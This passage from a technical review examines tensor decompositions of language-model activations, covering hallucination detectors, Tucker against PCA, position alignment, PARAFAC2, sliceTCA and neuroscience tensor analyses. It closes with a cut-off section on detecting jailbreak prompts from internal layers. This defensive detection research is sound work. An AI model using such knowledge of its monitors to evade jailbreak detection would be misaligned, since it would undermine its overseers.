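The comparison included two recent detectors that also learn from labels. HARP projects the last layer's activations onto a subspace derived from the matrix that turns them into token predictions. ACT-ViT keeps a reduced array of layers and tokens for each answer and feeds it to a small transformer. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the percent chance that it scores a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one (50 for guessing).

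| Model | Questions | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | NQ-Open | 67.7 | 79.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen | TruthfulQA | 77.5 | 85.4 | 87.8 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 88.8 | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen | TyDiQA-GP | 79.9 | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama | NQ-Open | 80.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 |
| Llama | TruthfulQA | 79.6 | 89.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama | TriviaQA | 82.5 | 87.8 | 84.7 |
| Llama | TyDiQA-GP | 75.0 | 79.4 | 82.5 |

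LOTUS scored higher than HARP in every setting, by 7.1 points on average. It scored higher than ACT-ViT in six of the eight settings, but two of those differences, 0.2 and 0.1 points, are far smaller than the variation between runs. ACT-ViT scored higher on TriviaQA, the largest dataset, where it needed 106 to 122 GB of stored activations and LOTUS needed 29 to 33 GB.

These scores depend on keeping all ten answers to a question together in either the training set or the test set. HARP's published code assigns each answer separately, so about 94% of the eligible questions appear in both sets, and a detector can score well by recognizing the question. Splitting by answer raised HARP's AUROC by 4 to 13 points and LOTUS's by 2 to 12.

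### Tucker against PCA of the same size

LOTUS differs from other detectors in its summaries and classifier as well as its multi-way structure, so beating them does not show that the structure helped. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP, replacing the two Tucker bases with ordinary PCA on the flattened summaries while keeping the 896 features and the random forest.

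With all the training data, Tucker was 0.38 to 0.80 points better than PCA in three of the four settings and 0.33 points worse in the other. A random projection to 896 features did 2 to 5 points worse than Tucker. Tucker's advantage in size was large, with 1.31 million coefficients for Llama against 52.2 million for PCA.

Fewer coefficients should help most when data are scarce. The next table shows Tucker's lead over PCA in AUROC points as the number of training questions shrinks. An asterisk marks cases where PCA produced fewer than 896 features because it can't extract more components than there are training answers.

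| Setting | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | −0.09* | −0.64 | 1.85 | 0.71 | −0.33 |
| Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | 0.18* | 5.06* | 1.33 | 1.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 3.98* | 2.70 | 2.91 | 2.66 | 0.80 |
| Llama, TyDiQA-GP | −0.44* | 3.84* | −1.23 | −0.03 | 0.51 |

Tucker outperformed PCA in several low-data settings, most consistently for Llama on TruthfulQA. The three largest leads are all marked with an asterisk, so they may come partly from PCA having fewer features. The experiment also refitted both sets of bases on the reduced data, although this step needs no labels and unlabelled answers are easy to generate. PCA might catch up if an analyst fitted it to many unlabelled answers and used the few labelled ones only for the classifier.

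Two further results suggest that the layer mode contributed little. Using a single layer vector for each summary, which reduced the number of features from 896 to 192, changed the AUROC by between −1.15 and +0.28 points. PCA on the best single layer came within 1.3 points of Tucker in all four settings. The signal for hallucination seems to take much the same form in neighbouring layers, so a detector gains little from tracking how it changes from layer to layer.

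The chosen layers were not ideal for both models either. For Llama, layers 3 to 11 gave a higher AUROC than layers 15 to 23, by 2.2 points on TruthfulQA and 1.5 on TyDiQA-GP.

LOTUS therefore supports Tucker as a compact form of compression, but gives little evidence on whether tensor methods find more meaningful features. Its basis vectors are not directions in the residual stream, so an auditor could not suppress one in the model and observe the effect. LOTUS takes the maximum over tokens separately for each coordinate, then gives each combination of layer and coordinate its own scale. The scaling also breaks multi-way structure, as described in the section on CP.

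### Adding a token mode and transferring the detector

Summarizing over all tokens discards their order. To test whether order matters, Sharma and colleagues cut each answer into two, four or eight consecutive parts, summarized each part, and added the parts as a third compressed mode. The best version improved the AUROC by only 0.37 points. The largest, with eight parts and 7,168 features, did worse than the original in all four settings, by up to 1.51 points. Answers had at most 64 tokens, so the result may not carry over to long texts. The next section covers how to align positions in texts of different lengths.

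The rotation ambiguity became a practical problem when a detector trained on Qwen was applied to Llama. Both models produce 896 features, but feature 12 in Qwen does not correspond to feature 12 in Llama. The detector scored 63.7 on Llama's TruthfulQA answers and 48.8 on its TyDiQA-GP answers, the latter no better than guessing.

To fix this, they had both models read the same answers and fitted a regression that translates one set of features into the other, without using hallucination labels. The Qwen detector then reached 87.4 and 77.3 on Llama. Across both directions, the translated detectors scored 1.8 to 6.0 points below detectors trained on the target model. A detector can therefore work across models even though its individual features mean nothing outside the model they came from. Auditors who name a particular feature can't rely on such a translation alone, because the regression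 matches whole sets of coordinates.

### Shared subspaces in vision transformers

Tucker-2 assumes that one set of bases suits all inputs. Solgi, Zhang and Madinei (2026), in *Tucker Bottleneck Attention for Multi-Dimensional Sequence Modeling*, tested this on transformers that predict the next frames of a video. The activations for one video clip form an array of frames × height × width × hidden dimensions. They compressed the first three modes but not the hidden dimensions.

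They fitted one set of bases to 128 training clips and applied it unchanged to 128 new clips, computing a separate core for each. For comparison, they ran an HOSVD on each new clip and also tried random bases. On two data sets, one of human motion and one of street scenes, the shared bases were nearly as accurate as the individual ones at all core sizes. The gap was slightly larger for the street scenes, which are more varied.

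Solgi and colleagues then built a model that runs its attention step on the core instead of on all tokens. Its squared error on the street scenes was 24.7% lower than a standard transformer's. An intermediate core of 1,287 entries per hidden dimension did better than a full-sized one of 3,200. At least for video, then, the model could run attention on the low-dimensional structure without losing accuracy.

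Video is a favourable case because row 5 of frame 2 is the same position in every clip and neighbouring positions tend to look alike, whereas text has no such grid. The test also left out the mode that matters most for an audit, because it did not measure whether clips share a small set of hidden directions.

### Image generators

An earlier study, *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting The Latent Space of GANs* (Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2021), did interpret individual basis vectors. It examined generative adversarial networks, which turn random vectors into images such as faces. The activations for one image form a channels × height × width array. A previous method, GANSpace, flattened this array and applied PCA. Oldfield and colleagues instead computed a separate orthogonal basis for each mode, using a Tucker-type method called multilinear PCA, and edited images by moving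 along the basis vectors.

Channel vectors mostly changed style, such as hair or skin colour. Height and width vectors changed geometry, such as the direction a face was turned. Combining vectors across modes produced changes that the researchers could not obtain with the flattened methods, such as a thicker forehead. To test how well each edit left other attributes unchanged, they generated 100 faces, changed the hair colour, sideways turn or up-and-down tilt of each, and used commercial face-analysis software to rate all three attributes. Their edits affected the other two attributes less than edits made with three competing methods did. For instance, GANSpace's tilt direction also changed hair colour.

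This separation follows partly from the design. A channel edit adds the same vector at every position in the image, so it cannot directly move anything. In this case, the array's modes do carry useful information that flattening discards.

The study gives much weaker evidence that the individual vectors are the right ones. Oldfield and colleagues kept all basis vectors in each mode, so each subspace was the whole space. Only sorting the vectors by variance selected one direction over another, and a Tucker decomposition leaves that choice to convention. They also picked the three directions by hand after looking at the edited images, and for their examples they chose starting images that looked realistic.

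### Counter-evidence from model weights

A larger study of language models found that tensor formats did worse than matrix formats, though for weights (the numbers a model learns in training and then keeps fixed) instead of activations. In *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression*, Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues (2026) compressed the weights of four models and measured how much worse they performed. For most of them the measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

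In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the attention weights were compressed with Tucker and the feed-forward weights with tensor trains, which are chains of small arrays. Applying tensor trains to all these weights in six layers saved 20.6% of the storage but raised perplexity from 11.7 to 36.7. Brief retraining lowered it to 21.3. At savings of about 17%, replacing the tensor trains in the feed-forward weights with a truncated SVD gave a perplexity of about 19, while the tensor-train versions exceeded 28. Storing the weights with fewer bits did better than almost all of these methods.

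The feed-forward result has little bearing on activations. A feed-forward weight matrix has only two natural axes, which Zagitov and colleagues had to split into twelve artificial pairs to use a tensor train. An activation array already has natural modes, such as layers and prompts.

Their experiment on mixture-of-experts models is a closer parallel. Each layer of these models contains many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Stacking the experts gives a three-way array with a natural expert mode. Tucker compression still damaged Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, much more than a matrix method called MoBE did at similar savings. MoBE also shares basis matrices among the experts but gives each expert a matrix of its own, so sharing alone does not explain the damage.

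In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, they compared two Tucker fits of equal storage. One kept all 32 expert directions, while the other kept only 20 and used the freed storage for more input and output directions. The fit with 20 did worse on every benchmark. Although experts are a natural mode, they did not lie in a small common subspace.

Layers may be like experts in this respect, so an analyst has to test whether they share a subspace. One reason to expect activations to be easier to compress, however, is that all layers write into the same residual stream, whereas experts have no such common record. The singular values also differ. In the stacked expert weights, they fall so slowly along the expert mode that, at a typical rate, the 100th would be about 79% of the first. In one of the LOTUS experiments, 64 of Qwen's 3,584 feature directions accounted for 65 to 66% of the variance among correct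 answers and 52 to 56% among hallucinated ones. Those figures describe maxima over tokens in single layers, and they leave a third to a half of the variance outside the 64 directions.

Zagitov and colleagues' explanation for the failure does apply to activations. Tucker methods minimize the total squared error over all entries, but a model can depend heavily on a few entries that contribute almost nothing to that total. In one weight matrix of Llama 2, a truncated SVD had to keep at least 1,500 singular values to restore a single critical weight. A Tucker fit that explains 95% of the sum of squared activations could likewise miss a direction that controls whether the model refuses a request. An analyst can test for this by putting the reconstructed activations back into the model and checking whether its answers change.

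## Whether token positions fit a multi-way model

Token positions in ordinary text don't meet Tan and Meyer's rule for a proper mode, because position 7 in one prompt has no fixed relation to position 7 in another, and a five-token prompt has no position 7. Treating positions as a mode anyway makes a single feature look like several.

### One feature at three positions

Suppose a model represents "animal" as a hidden direction d, which appears on the animal word and nowhere else. Three prompts of three tokens each contain one such word. The table shows how much of d each token contains:

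| Prompt | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs bark loudly | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Some cats sleep | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She rides horses | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A CP component adds the outer product of a prompt profile and a position profile to this table. Each product has rank one, so two components can produce a table of rank two at most. This table has rank three, because no row is a weighted sum of the other two. CP therefore needs three components ("animal at position 1", "animal at position 2" and "animal at position 3") to represent one feature.

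These three components are not unique either. They have the same layer profile and the same hidden profile, so they differ only in the table of prompts by positions. The rotation ambiguity of matrices applies to that table and leaves six free parameters. Another exact fit has the position profiles (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), and an analyst could mistake the first for a feature of whole prompts. Every exact fit with three components still contains the direction d three times, so several components with nearly identical hidden and layer profiles are a warning that one feature may have occurred in different places.

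In a larger sample, the number of components equals the number of different positions at which the word occurs, up to 128 in the Llama array. With fewer components, the fit misses part of the feature. In the example, a single component captures at most a third of the sum of squares.

Features that persist across tokens fit the model better. Attention can carry information forward, so suppose every token after the animal word also contains d. The rows become (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). Their rank is still three, but one component now captures 84% of the sum of squares. A feature such as "French", which is present throughout the prompt, may need only one component. A position mode is therefore better suited to features of whole texts than to features of single words.

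### Templates, roles, padding and pooling

One remedy is to write prompts in which each word position has the same grammatical role. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", built from 77 occupations and five verbs, in which the second word is always the subject. But a tokenizer may split a long occupation name into two tokens and shift everything after it, so an analyst has to choose short words or keep only the last token of each word.

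Findings from templates may not hold for ordinary text. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they move from repeated laboratory tasks to natural behaviour. Williams and Linderman (2021), in *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit*, point out that natural actions never repeat exactly, so each is in a sense its own condition with a single trial. Templates also require the auditor to guess in advance which sentences will bring out the undesirable behaviour.

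Aligning tokens by grammatical role is less restrictive. A role mode, with entries such as subject, verb and object, replaces the position mode. "Dogs" and "cats" are both subjects and "horses" is an object, so the rank of the example falls from three to two. The analyst needs a parser and must drop tokens without a role and treat the object of "Some cats sleep" as missing. The roles also come from the analyst's grammar, which may not match the structure the model uses.

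Padding short prompts gives all prompts the same length but leaves the animal words where they were, so the rank of the example stays at three. The software must ignore the added entries, as it does with held-out data, or some components will describe the padding. Padding at the end aligns the first tokens of all prompts. To study how the model predicts the next token, it makes more sense to pad at the front, which aligns the last tokens.

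The same question arises for brain recordings when trials differ in length. *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis* (Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic, 2024) discusses trimming, masking and time-warping, which stretches or compresses trials. Warping assumes that the underlying signals stretch with the trial, while trimming suits signals whose speed doesn't depend on trial length. Stretching a 20-token prompt to 128 positions would align its beginning, middle and end with those of other prompts, but it wouldn't align corresponding words.

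Pooling over tokens removes the position mode. In the example, averaging leaves each prompt with one third of d, so one component is enough. Averaging also preserves CP structure, because each component's position profile averages to a single number that can be multiplied into its prompt weights. Taking maxima, as LOTUS does, is not guaranteed to preserve it. However, averaging weakens features that appear on single words. In a prompt of 128 tokens, one animal word contributes 1/128 of its original strength.

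### PARAFAC2

In 1972 Harshman proposed a second model, PARAFAC2, for tables whose columns correspond but whose rows do not. Kiers, ten Berge and Bro (1999), in *PARAFAC2*, showed how to fit it directly to the data. For activations from one layer, let X_p be the table for prompt p, with a row for each position and a column for each hidden dimension. The model is

X_p ≈ B_p D_p H′, with B_p′B_p = Φ for every p.

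H contains the hidden profiles, which all prompts share. The diagonal matrix D_p contains the weight of each component in prompt p. B_p contains prompt p's position profiles and has one row per token, so prompts can differ in length.

The condition on Φ limits how much the position profiles can vary between prompts. Each entry of Φ is the inner product of two profiles, and it must be the same in every prompt. Since D_p accounts for overall strength, the condition in effect fixes the cosine between each pair of profiles. *An AO-ADMM approach to constraining PARAFAC2 on all modes* (2021) points out that without this condition, the model would be an ordinary matrix factorization of all the prompts stacked together, which is generally not unique.

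The animal example fits one PARAFAC2 component, because a single feature has no pairs to constrain. Suppose we add a second feature for "plural". In "Dogs bark", both features occur on the first word, so their position profiles have a cosine of 1. In "The dog chewed our shoes", the animal feature occurs on "dog" and the plural feature on "shoes", so the cosine is 0 and no single Φ fits both sentences. The condition would hold if two features always occurred on different words, or if every prompt had the same template after an opening of variable length, so that all profiles shifted together.

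To fit the model, Kiers and colleagues write B_p as P_pF, where P_p has orthonormal columns and F is a small R × R matrix that all prompts share. Multiplying X_p by P_p′ replaces its positions with R rows that correspond across prompts. The algorithm alternates between finding the best P_p for each prompt and running one round of CP updates on the resulting array. It often stops too early. On larger simulated data without noise, 70% of runs fell short of the best solution by a strict criterion, so Kiers and colleagues recommend many starts, including one based on PCA.

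### How many prompts PARAFAC2 needs

Mathematicians have proved less about PARAFAC2 than about CP. In *Some Uniqueness Results for PARAFAC2*, ten Berge and Kiers (1996) studied the case of two components. They assumed that the two hidden profiles are not proportional, that Φ is positive definite (so neither component's position profile is a multiple of the other's), and that every table contains both components, in a ratio that differs from table to table. Five tables are then always enough for a unique solution, and four are enough except in special cases that have zero probability for random data. Three are enough only if the weights in D_p cannot be negative.

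For more components, Kiers and colleagues cite a theorem that requires at least R(R + 1)(R + 2)(R + 3)/24 tables, along with other conditions. That is 15 tables for three components and about 4.4 million for 100. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kiers and colleagues conjectured, from a count of equations and unknowns, that four tables are enough for any number of components, and they tested this in simulations. In 40 data sets with four tables and three to six components, the algorithm recovered the original profiles every time. With three tables, it recovered the shared profiles (the counterpart of H) in only 9 of 40 data sets, although the fit was almost perfect in all 40.

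*SPARTan* (2017), a version of PARAFAC2 for large data sets, cites four tables as enough for uniqueness in general, but the proof covers only two components. Two papers from 2024, *tPARAFAC2* and *PARAFAC2-based Coupled Matrix and Tensor Factorizations with Constraints*, say only that the model is unique "under certain conditions".

Activation data will probably include enough prompts, but too few of them may contain every component. The proof for two components needs tables in which both are present, and the simulations for more components also used tables that contained all of them. Kiers and colleagues warn that with more than two components, uniqueness may fail if too few tables contain them all. A typical prompt contains only a few of a model's features, so an analyst who fits 100 components may not have a single prompt with all 100.

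### Merging prompts and positions

In a companion paper with the same main title, *PARAFAC2*, Bro, Andersson and Kiers (1999) tested the model on a problem much like shifting words. They took 15 juice samples from sugar factories and ran them through chromatography, which separates the substances in a liquid by how long they take to pass through a column. They collected 28 fractions of each sample as it left the column and measured the fluorescence of every fraction. The times shifted greatly between samples, so fraction 10 of one sample did not correspond to fraction 10 of another.

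A four-way CP fit gave several components with suspiciously similar spectra. Fits from different starting points agreed, so comparing them did not reveal a problem, but in a split-half analysis the components differed markedly between one group of eight samples and another of seven. PARAFAC2 gave different and more plausible spectra, which changed less between the two groups.

To check these spectra without assuming anything about the shifts, the researchers merged samples and fractions into one mode and fitted an ordinary three-way CP model. Each component then had a separate weight for every fraction of every sample, so shifts in time did not violate the model. The excitation and emission modes still made the decomposition unique. With four components, the merged fit had a core consistency of 96.3, compared with 20.6 for five, and its spectra closely matched those from PARAFAC2.

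The same step is possible with activations because they have a layer mode as well as hidden dimensions. Merging prompts and positions turns the Llama array into 128,000 tokens × 32 layers × 4,096 hidden dimensions. The animal feature then needs only one component, whose token profile is high wherever an animal word occurs. Prompts of different lengths contribute different numbers of rows. Each component has 132,128 numbers instead of 5,256, but with 100 components the array still has about 1,270 entries for every fitted number.

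In return, the analyst loses any help from positions in separating features, so two features with proportional layer profiles remain mixed.

The analyst can test the position mode by comparing four-way CP with the merged fit. If both find much the same hidden directions, aligning the prompts by position has probably done little harm. If the directions differ, the analyst should question the alignment before interpreting the components. Bro and colleagues prefer PARAFAC2 when its condition holds, because the extra structure reduces the influence of noise. In their simulations, it estimated concentrations better than CP even when the condition failed moderately, with the cosine between the most affected pair of time profiles rising from about 0.58 in the first sample to 0.76 in the last. In text, the condition can fail by much more, because the cosine between the position profiles of two word-level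 features can be 0 in one prompt and 1 in another.

### Slice tensor component analysis

Pellegrino and colleagues developed a more flexible method, slice tensor component analysis (sliceTCA), for recordings of neurons over time and repeated trials. A CP component of such data is the outer product of three vectors. A sliceTCA component is the outer product of one vector and a whole table, so only one mode needs a fixed profile. With prompts as trials, positions as time points and hidden dimensions as neurons, the formula for one layer is

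x_pth ≈ Σ d_h M_pt + Σ b_t N_ph + Σ a_p Q_th,

where each sum runs over the components of one kind. The tables M, N and Q are free. The next table gives the counterparts of the three kinds for 1,000 prompts, 128 positions and 4,096 hidden dimensions, where a CP component would have 5,224 numbers.

| Kind of component | What stays fixed in activations | What can vary | Numbers per component |
|---|---|---|---|
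| Neuron-slicing | One hidden direction | Its strength at every token | 132,096 |
| Time-slicing | One course over positions | The direction in each prompt | 4,096,128 |
| Trial-slicing | One sequence of activation vectors | Its overall strength in each prompt | 525,288 |

A single neuron-slicing component describes the animal feature, with the table of prompts by positions as M. Fitting only components of this kind amounts to ordinary matrix factorization. The model then assumes nothing about how prompts and positions combine, so misaligned words are no longer a problem, but the rotation ambiguity returns.

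Pellegrino and colleagues identify two ways to change a sliceTCA solution without changing the fit. The first is to mix components of the same kind through any invertible matrix, as in PCA without its constraints. The second is to move a term between components of different kinds. For any vector z, adding d_h b_t z_p to a time-slicing component and subtracting it from a neuron-slicing one leaves the total unchanged.

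They remove this freedom in three steps. The first minimizes the squared error. The second keeps the fit but divides it among the three kinds to minimize the sum of the squared sizes of their contributions. The third makes the components of each kind orthogonal and sorts them by explained variance. They prove that the result is unique if each step has a unique solution, under weak conditions. This is uniqueness by convention, like that of the HOSVD, because other criteria for the second and third steps can give other components.

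SliceTCA described brain activity well in three data sets. The first contained recordings of 182 neurons from a monkey's motor areas, taken at 150 time points in each of 511 reaching movements. Pellegrino and colleagues reduced the recordings to 12 components in different ways and used them to predict the hand's speed and direction. Trial-slicing components gave much better predictions than CP or neuron-slicing components.

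The comparison with CP is uneven, because a trial-slicing component has 27,811 numbers here and a CP component has 843. But size can't explain the advantage over neuron-slicing components, which have 76,832 numbers each. In this task, groups of neurons fired in set sequences, and a trial-slicing component can describe a whole sequence at once. Adding one time-slicing component revealed a signal that peaked about 100 milliseconds before the movement and was closely related to the reach target.

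In the second data set, from the brains of mice performing a motor task, three trial-slicing and three neuron-slicing components fitted the data as well as 18 CP components. In the third, which covered several regions of the mouse brain, eight components of all three kinds explained 33 to 49% of the activity, depending on the region, and separated the regions more clearly than CP did.

The trials in these recordings shared a time axis. In the reaching data, every trial ran from one second before the movement to half a second after it. Pellegrino and colleagues caution that sliceTCA may be a poor fit for data without a systematic trial structure, and call time-warping "a thorny issue" when nobody knows which events to align. Free text has both problems. Time-slicing and trial-slicing components would suit templated prompts, where a given position has the same meaning in every prompt.

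### How position and content combine

The choice of remedy depends partly on how the network stores position. In an additive model, each position adds its own vector, whatever the prompt contains. In the multiplicative model behind CP, a position makes a given feature stronger or weaker.

An early study used the additive form. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, first released in 2023, split each activation vector from prompt p and position t in a given layer into

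overall mean + position vector_t + context vector_p + residual_pt.

A position vector is the average activation at one position across prompts, minus the overall mean. A context vector is the average activation across positions in one prompt, minus the same mean. In GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the position vectors lay close to a subspace of about 9 to 13 dimensions and traced a smooth curve. The position and context vectors were nearly orthogonal in GPT-2 and BERT, with an average cosine of about 0.05, but less so in Llama 2, where the average cosine was 0.19 to 0.32.

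Relative to the centred activations, the size of the position part was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 and BERT, about 0.3 in BLOOM and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. The sizes probably differ because GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector to each token at the input, whereas Llama 2 applies position inside the attention step.

This supports an additive position effect, but does not rule out a multiplicative one, because any array can be split into means and a residual containing everything else. In the animal example, every prompt and every position has the same average, so all position and context vectors are zero. The overall mean accounts for a third of the sum of squares and the residual for the rest. For CP, the centring step recommended earlier, which subtracts the average over prompts at each position, removes the overall mean and the position vectors exactly.

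Zhang and McCoy's account does contain a product, though of another kind. They build on tensor product representations, which combine a vector f for a word (the filler) with a vector r for its place in the structure (the role). The representation of a sentence is

W vec(f₁r₁′ + f₂r₂′ + f₃r₃′) + b,

where vec turns the sum of outer products into one long vector and W maps it to the model's hidden dimensions. The product lets "the actor will see the chef" differ from "the chef will see the actor", which a plain sum of word vectors can't do.

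Zhang and McCoy trained such encoders to reproduce the activations at the full stop, which they treated as a summary of the sentence, in three language models: Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. The encoders explained more than 60% of the variance in each of these models, and more than 90% in three models built to produce sentence embeddings. Zhang and McCoy also changed the subject of a sentence inside the language models by adding the difference that the encoder predicted. The effects across layers and positions were almost the same as when they copied in activations from a real sentence with the new subject (correlations of at least 0.9998).

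However, a good fit is only weak evidence for the product. The formula sums over roles, so an additive model with a separate vector for each word–role pair, such as "actor as subject" or "actor as object", could fit just as well. The encoders in the intervention experiment used 128 numbers per filler and 4 per role, which is enough for the 82 words and three roles to have linearly independent vectors. If they do, W can assign every word–role pair a vector unrelated to the others. A better test is whether an encoder can predict pairs missing from its training data. Zhang and McCoy report an exploratory experiment in which it could.

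Even if the activations do contain such a product, it differs from the one in CP. Each CP component multiplies a fixed hidden direction by a number for each position. In a tensor product representation, changing the role generally changes the direction itself, so "actor as subject" and "actor as object" would need separate CP components.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer support for addition. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences that five independent hidden processes produced together. To predict the next token, a model must track the probable state of each process. It could represent every combination of states jointly, which takes 242 dimensions, or give each process its own two-dimensional subspace and add the parts, which takes 10.

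After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The subspaces for the five processes were close to orthogonal. When Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, separate subspaces could no longer hold all the information needed for the best prediction. The models still learned the low-dimensional representation early in training, and with enough noise their representations later took up more dimensions.

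This result is compatible with Zhang and McCoy's, even though theirs involves tensor products. Shai and colleagues rejected a product over all parts at once, whereas a tensor product representation multiplies each filler only by its own role and then adds the results. But Shai and colleagues' evidence comes from small models and artificial data, and the parts were processes running side by side at every position. It does not show whether a feature's strength follows the same pattern across positions in different prompts, as a CP position profile requires.

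## CP decompositions of brain recordings and of network activations

Brain recordings resemble network activations more closely than any other data that researchers routinely factorize with CP. An experimenter records many neurons while an animal repeats a task, and stores the activity as a neurons × time × trials array. These axes correspond to hidden dimensions, token positions and prompts in a network. Alex Williams, Tony Hyun Kim and colleagues popularized applying CP to neural data in 2018, under the name tensor component analysis (TCA).

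### Cell groups in simulated networks and in mice

A TCA component describes a group of neurons whose activity rises and falls together. Williams and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network whose structure they knew. Two input signals drove a population of neurons, and each signal's strength varied from trial to trial. A two-component fit recovered how strongly each neuron was connected to each signal, along with each signal's time course and its strength on each trial. They also unfolded the array and applied PCA and independent component analysis, which picks the mixture whose factors are most statistically independent, but neither method recovered the connections.

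This simulated network satisfied the CP equation apart from noise, so the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real networks have this form. For a harder test, Williams and colleagues simulated a recurrent network, in which neurons feed back into one another, and trained it to report whether a noisy input was positive or negative on average. The activity of such a network need not have CP form, but the decomposition still found a group of neurons for each answer, and the trial profiles showed their responses developing over training.

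They then applied TCA to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of mice running through a maze with one junction, where the rewarded side changed during the experiment. Some components had trial profiles that separated left turns from right turns, although the decomposition had no information about the turns. Hong and colleagues later used part of these data, an array of 282 neurons, 110 time steps and 300 runs (9.3 million numbers), to test other measures of error.

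### Coactivations in a monkey's brain

*Generalized Canonical Polyadic Tensor Decompositions with General Symmetry* (Mulrooney and Hong, 2026) analyzed recordings from a monkey that was trying to move a cursor to one of four targets through a brain–machine interface, which translates neural activity into movement. The data covered 43 neurons, 200 time steps and 88 trials.

Mulrooney and Hong replaced this array with a 43 × 43 × 88 array of coactivations, which measure how strongly each pair of neurons was active together in each trial. To compute a coactivation, they multiplied the two neurons' activity at every time step and added up the products. If one neuron's activity is (1, 2, 0) and the other's is (2, 4, 0), their coactivation is 2 + 8 + 0 = 10. When factorizing the new array, Mulrooney and Hong used the same neuron profiles for both neuron modes, because the order of the two neurons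 doesn't matter. They also allowed no negative entries.

They tried seven values of R from 2 to 20 and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the trials into four groups by their weights on the components. With six components, the groups matched the four targets perfectly, even though the decomposition had not used the target labels. But they used the labels to judge the fits, so an analyst without labels would not have known that six was a good choice. They also didn't report how well the same clustering works with PCA, and four directions of movement may be easy to tell apart by any method.

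Coactivations could also help with misaligned text, because they don't depend on when the activity occurs. If both neurons in the example respond one step later, with activities (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 4), their coactivation is still 10. The same calculation for pairs of hidden dimensions, summed over token positions, would give "Dogs bark loudly", "Some cats sleep" and "She rides horses" identical tables for the "animal" feature, so one component would be enough, whereas ordinary CP needs three.

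Coactivations take up much more memory than the activations themselves. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 hidden dimensions, the coactivations for a single layer fill an array of 16.8 billion numbers, as many as the original Llama array has for all 32 layers. The CP form is also exact only if different features occur on different tokens. In "Dogs bark", the first word both names an animal and is plural, so the two features appear in the coactivations as a single direction, the sum of their separate directions.

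Mulrooney and Hong factorized counts of the messages that the 200 most active users of a social network exchanged on each of 193 days. When they used squared error, three of the five largest components seemed to isolate the same user, and the other two a single day. An error measure designed for counts gave components that covered more users and longer periods. Activations aren't counts, but a few very large entries can dominate components in the same way.

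### Why repeated trials suit the model

Experimenters can make time steps comparable across trials by aligning the trials to a shared event. *Single-Trial Representations of Decision-Related Variables by Decomposed Frontal Corticostriatal Ensemble Activity* (2024) applied TCA to the activity of neurons in the frontal cortex and the striatum. The researchers aligned all trials to the moment of the animal's choice, so each time step had the same timing relative to the choice in every trial. They measured firing in a 200-millisecond window that moved in steps of 50 milliseconds. They chose this window over a 50-millisecond one because it gave components with a better signal-to-noise ratio.

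The only comparable event in free text is the end of the prompt, and aligning prompts there leaves the earlier tokens unmatched. When measurements are taken at slightly different times, Tan and Meyer suggest grouping nearby time points, so that samples taken after three and four hours share a label. This works for small shifts, but not for an animal word that can appear anywhere in a prompt.

Repeated trials also provide the variation that CP needs, because each trial involves much the same processes at different strengths, which is the situation Cattell had in mind. The experimenter keeps most other things constant. In the monkey data, trials differed mainly in which of four targets the animal aimed for, so a handful of components could describe the differences. By contrast, a thousand ordinary prompts differ in topic, language, style, length and much else, and most features are absent from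 most of them.

Even with good alignment, CP can miss structure, such as the firing sequences that Pellegrino and colleagues captured with sliceTCA.

Researchers have also applied TCA to artificial networks that perform a repeated task. Ghosh, Habashy and colleagues (2025), in *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction*, trained small networks to locate a sound from the difference between the signals at the two ears. All inputs were pure tones of the same frequency, so trials were easy to compare. The researchers used TCA to explore the networks' activity and to compare trained networks with each other.

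The researchers used a separate analysis to explain how the networks solve the task. Closer study suggested that the networks subtract pairs of signals and find the pair that nearly cancels, although at first they had seemed to detect signals that arrived at the same moment. A model with only six parameters reproduced their behaviour very well. A component can describe which units are active together and when, but to find the computation, the researchers needed a simpler model that they could check against the network.

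### Detecting jailbreaks one layer at a time

Two studies have applied CP to language models that read ordinary prompts. Both aimed to detect jailbreaks, and neither used templates. Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, examined GPT-J and Mamba-2. The second is a state-space model, which carries information from token to token through a running state instead of attention. They used 240 prompts for GPT-J and 400 for Mamba-2, and analyzed six layers of each model as follows:

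1. Run jailbreak and benign prompts through the model and save one layer's activations. For GPT-J, these are either the output of the attention step or the output of the whole layer. For Mamba-2, they are the output of the "mixer", which does the job of attention, or of the whole block.
2. Stack the activations into an array of prompts × positions × hidden dimensions.
3. Fit a CP decomposition and keep only the prompt profiles, so that R numbers describe each prompt.
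4. Train a classifier on these numbers with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the prompts serves once as the test set.

The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for two of the four classifiers tested: a random forest and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a flat boundary. An F1 score combines the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks with the share of jailbreaks the classifier flags. The layers are 4, 5, 15, 16, 26 and 27 for GPT-J, and 6, 7, 31, 32, 62 and 63 for Mamba-2.

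| Activations | Classifier | Early | Early | Middle | Middle | Final | Final |
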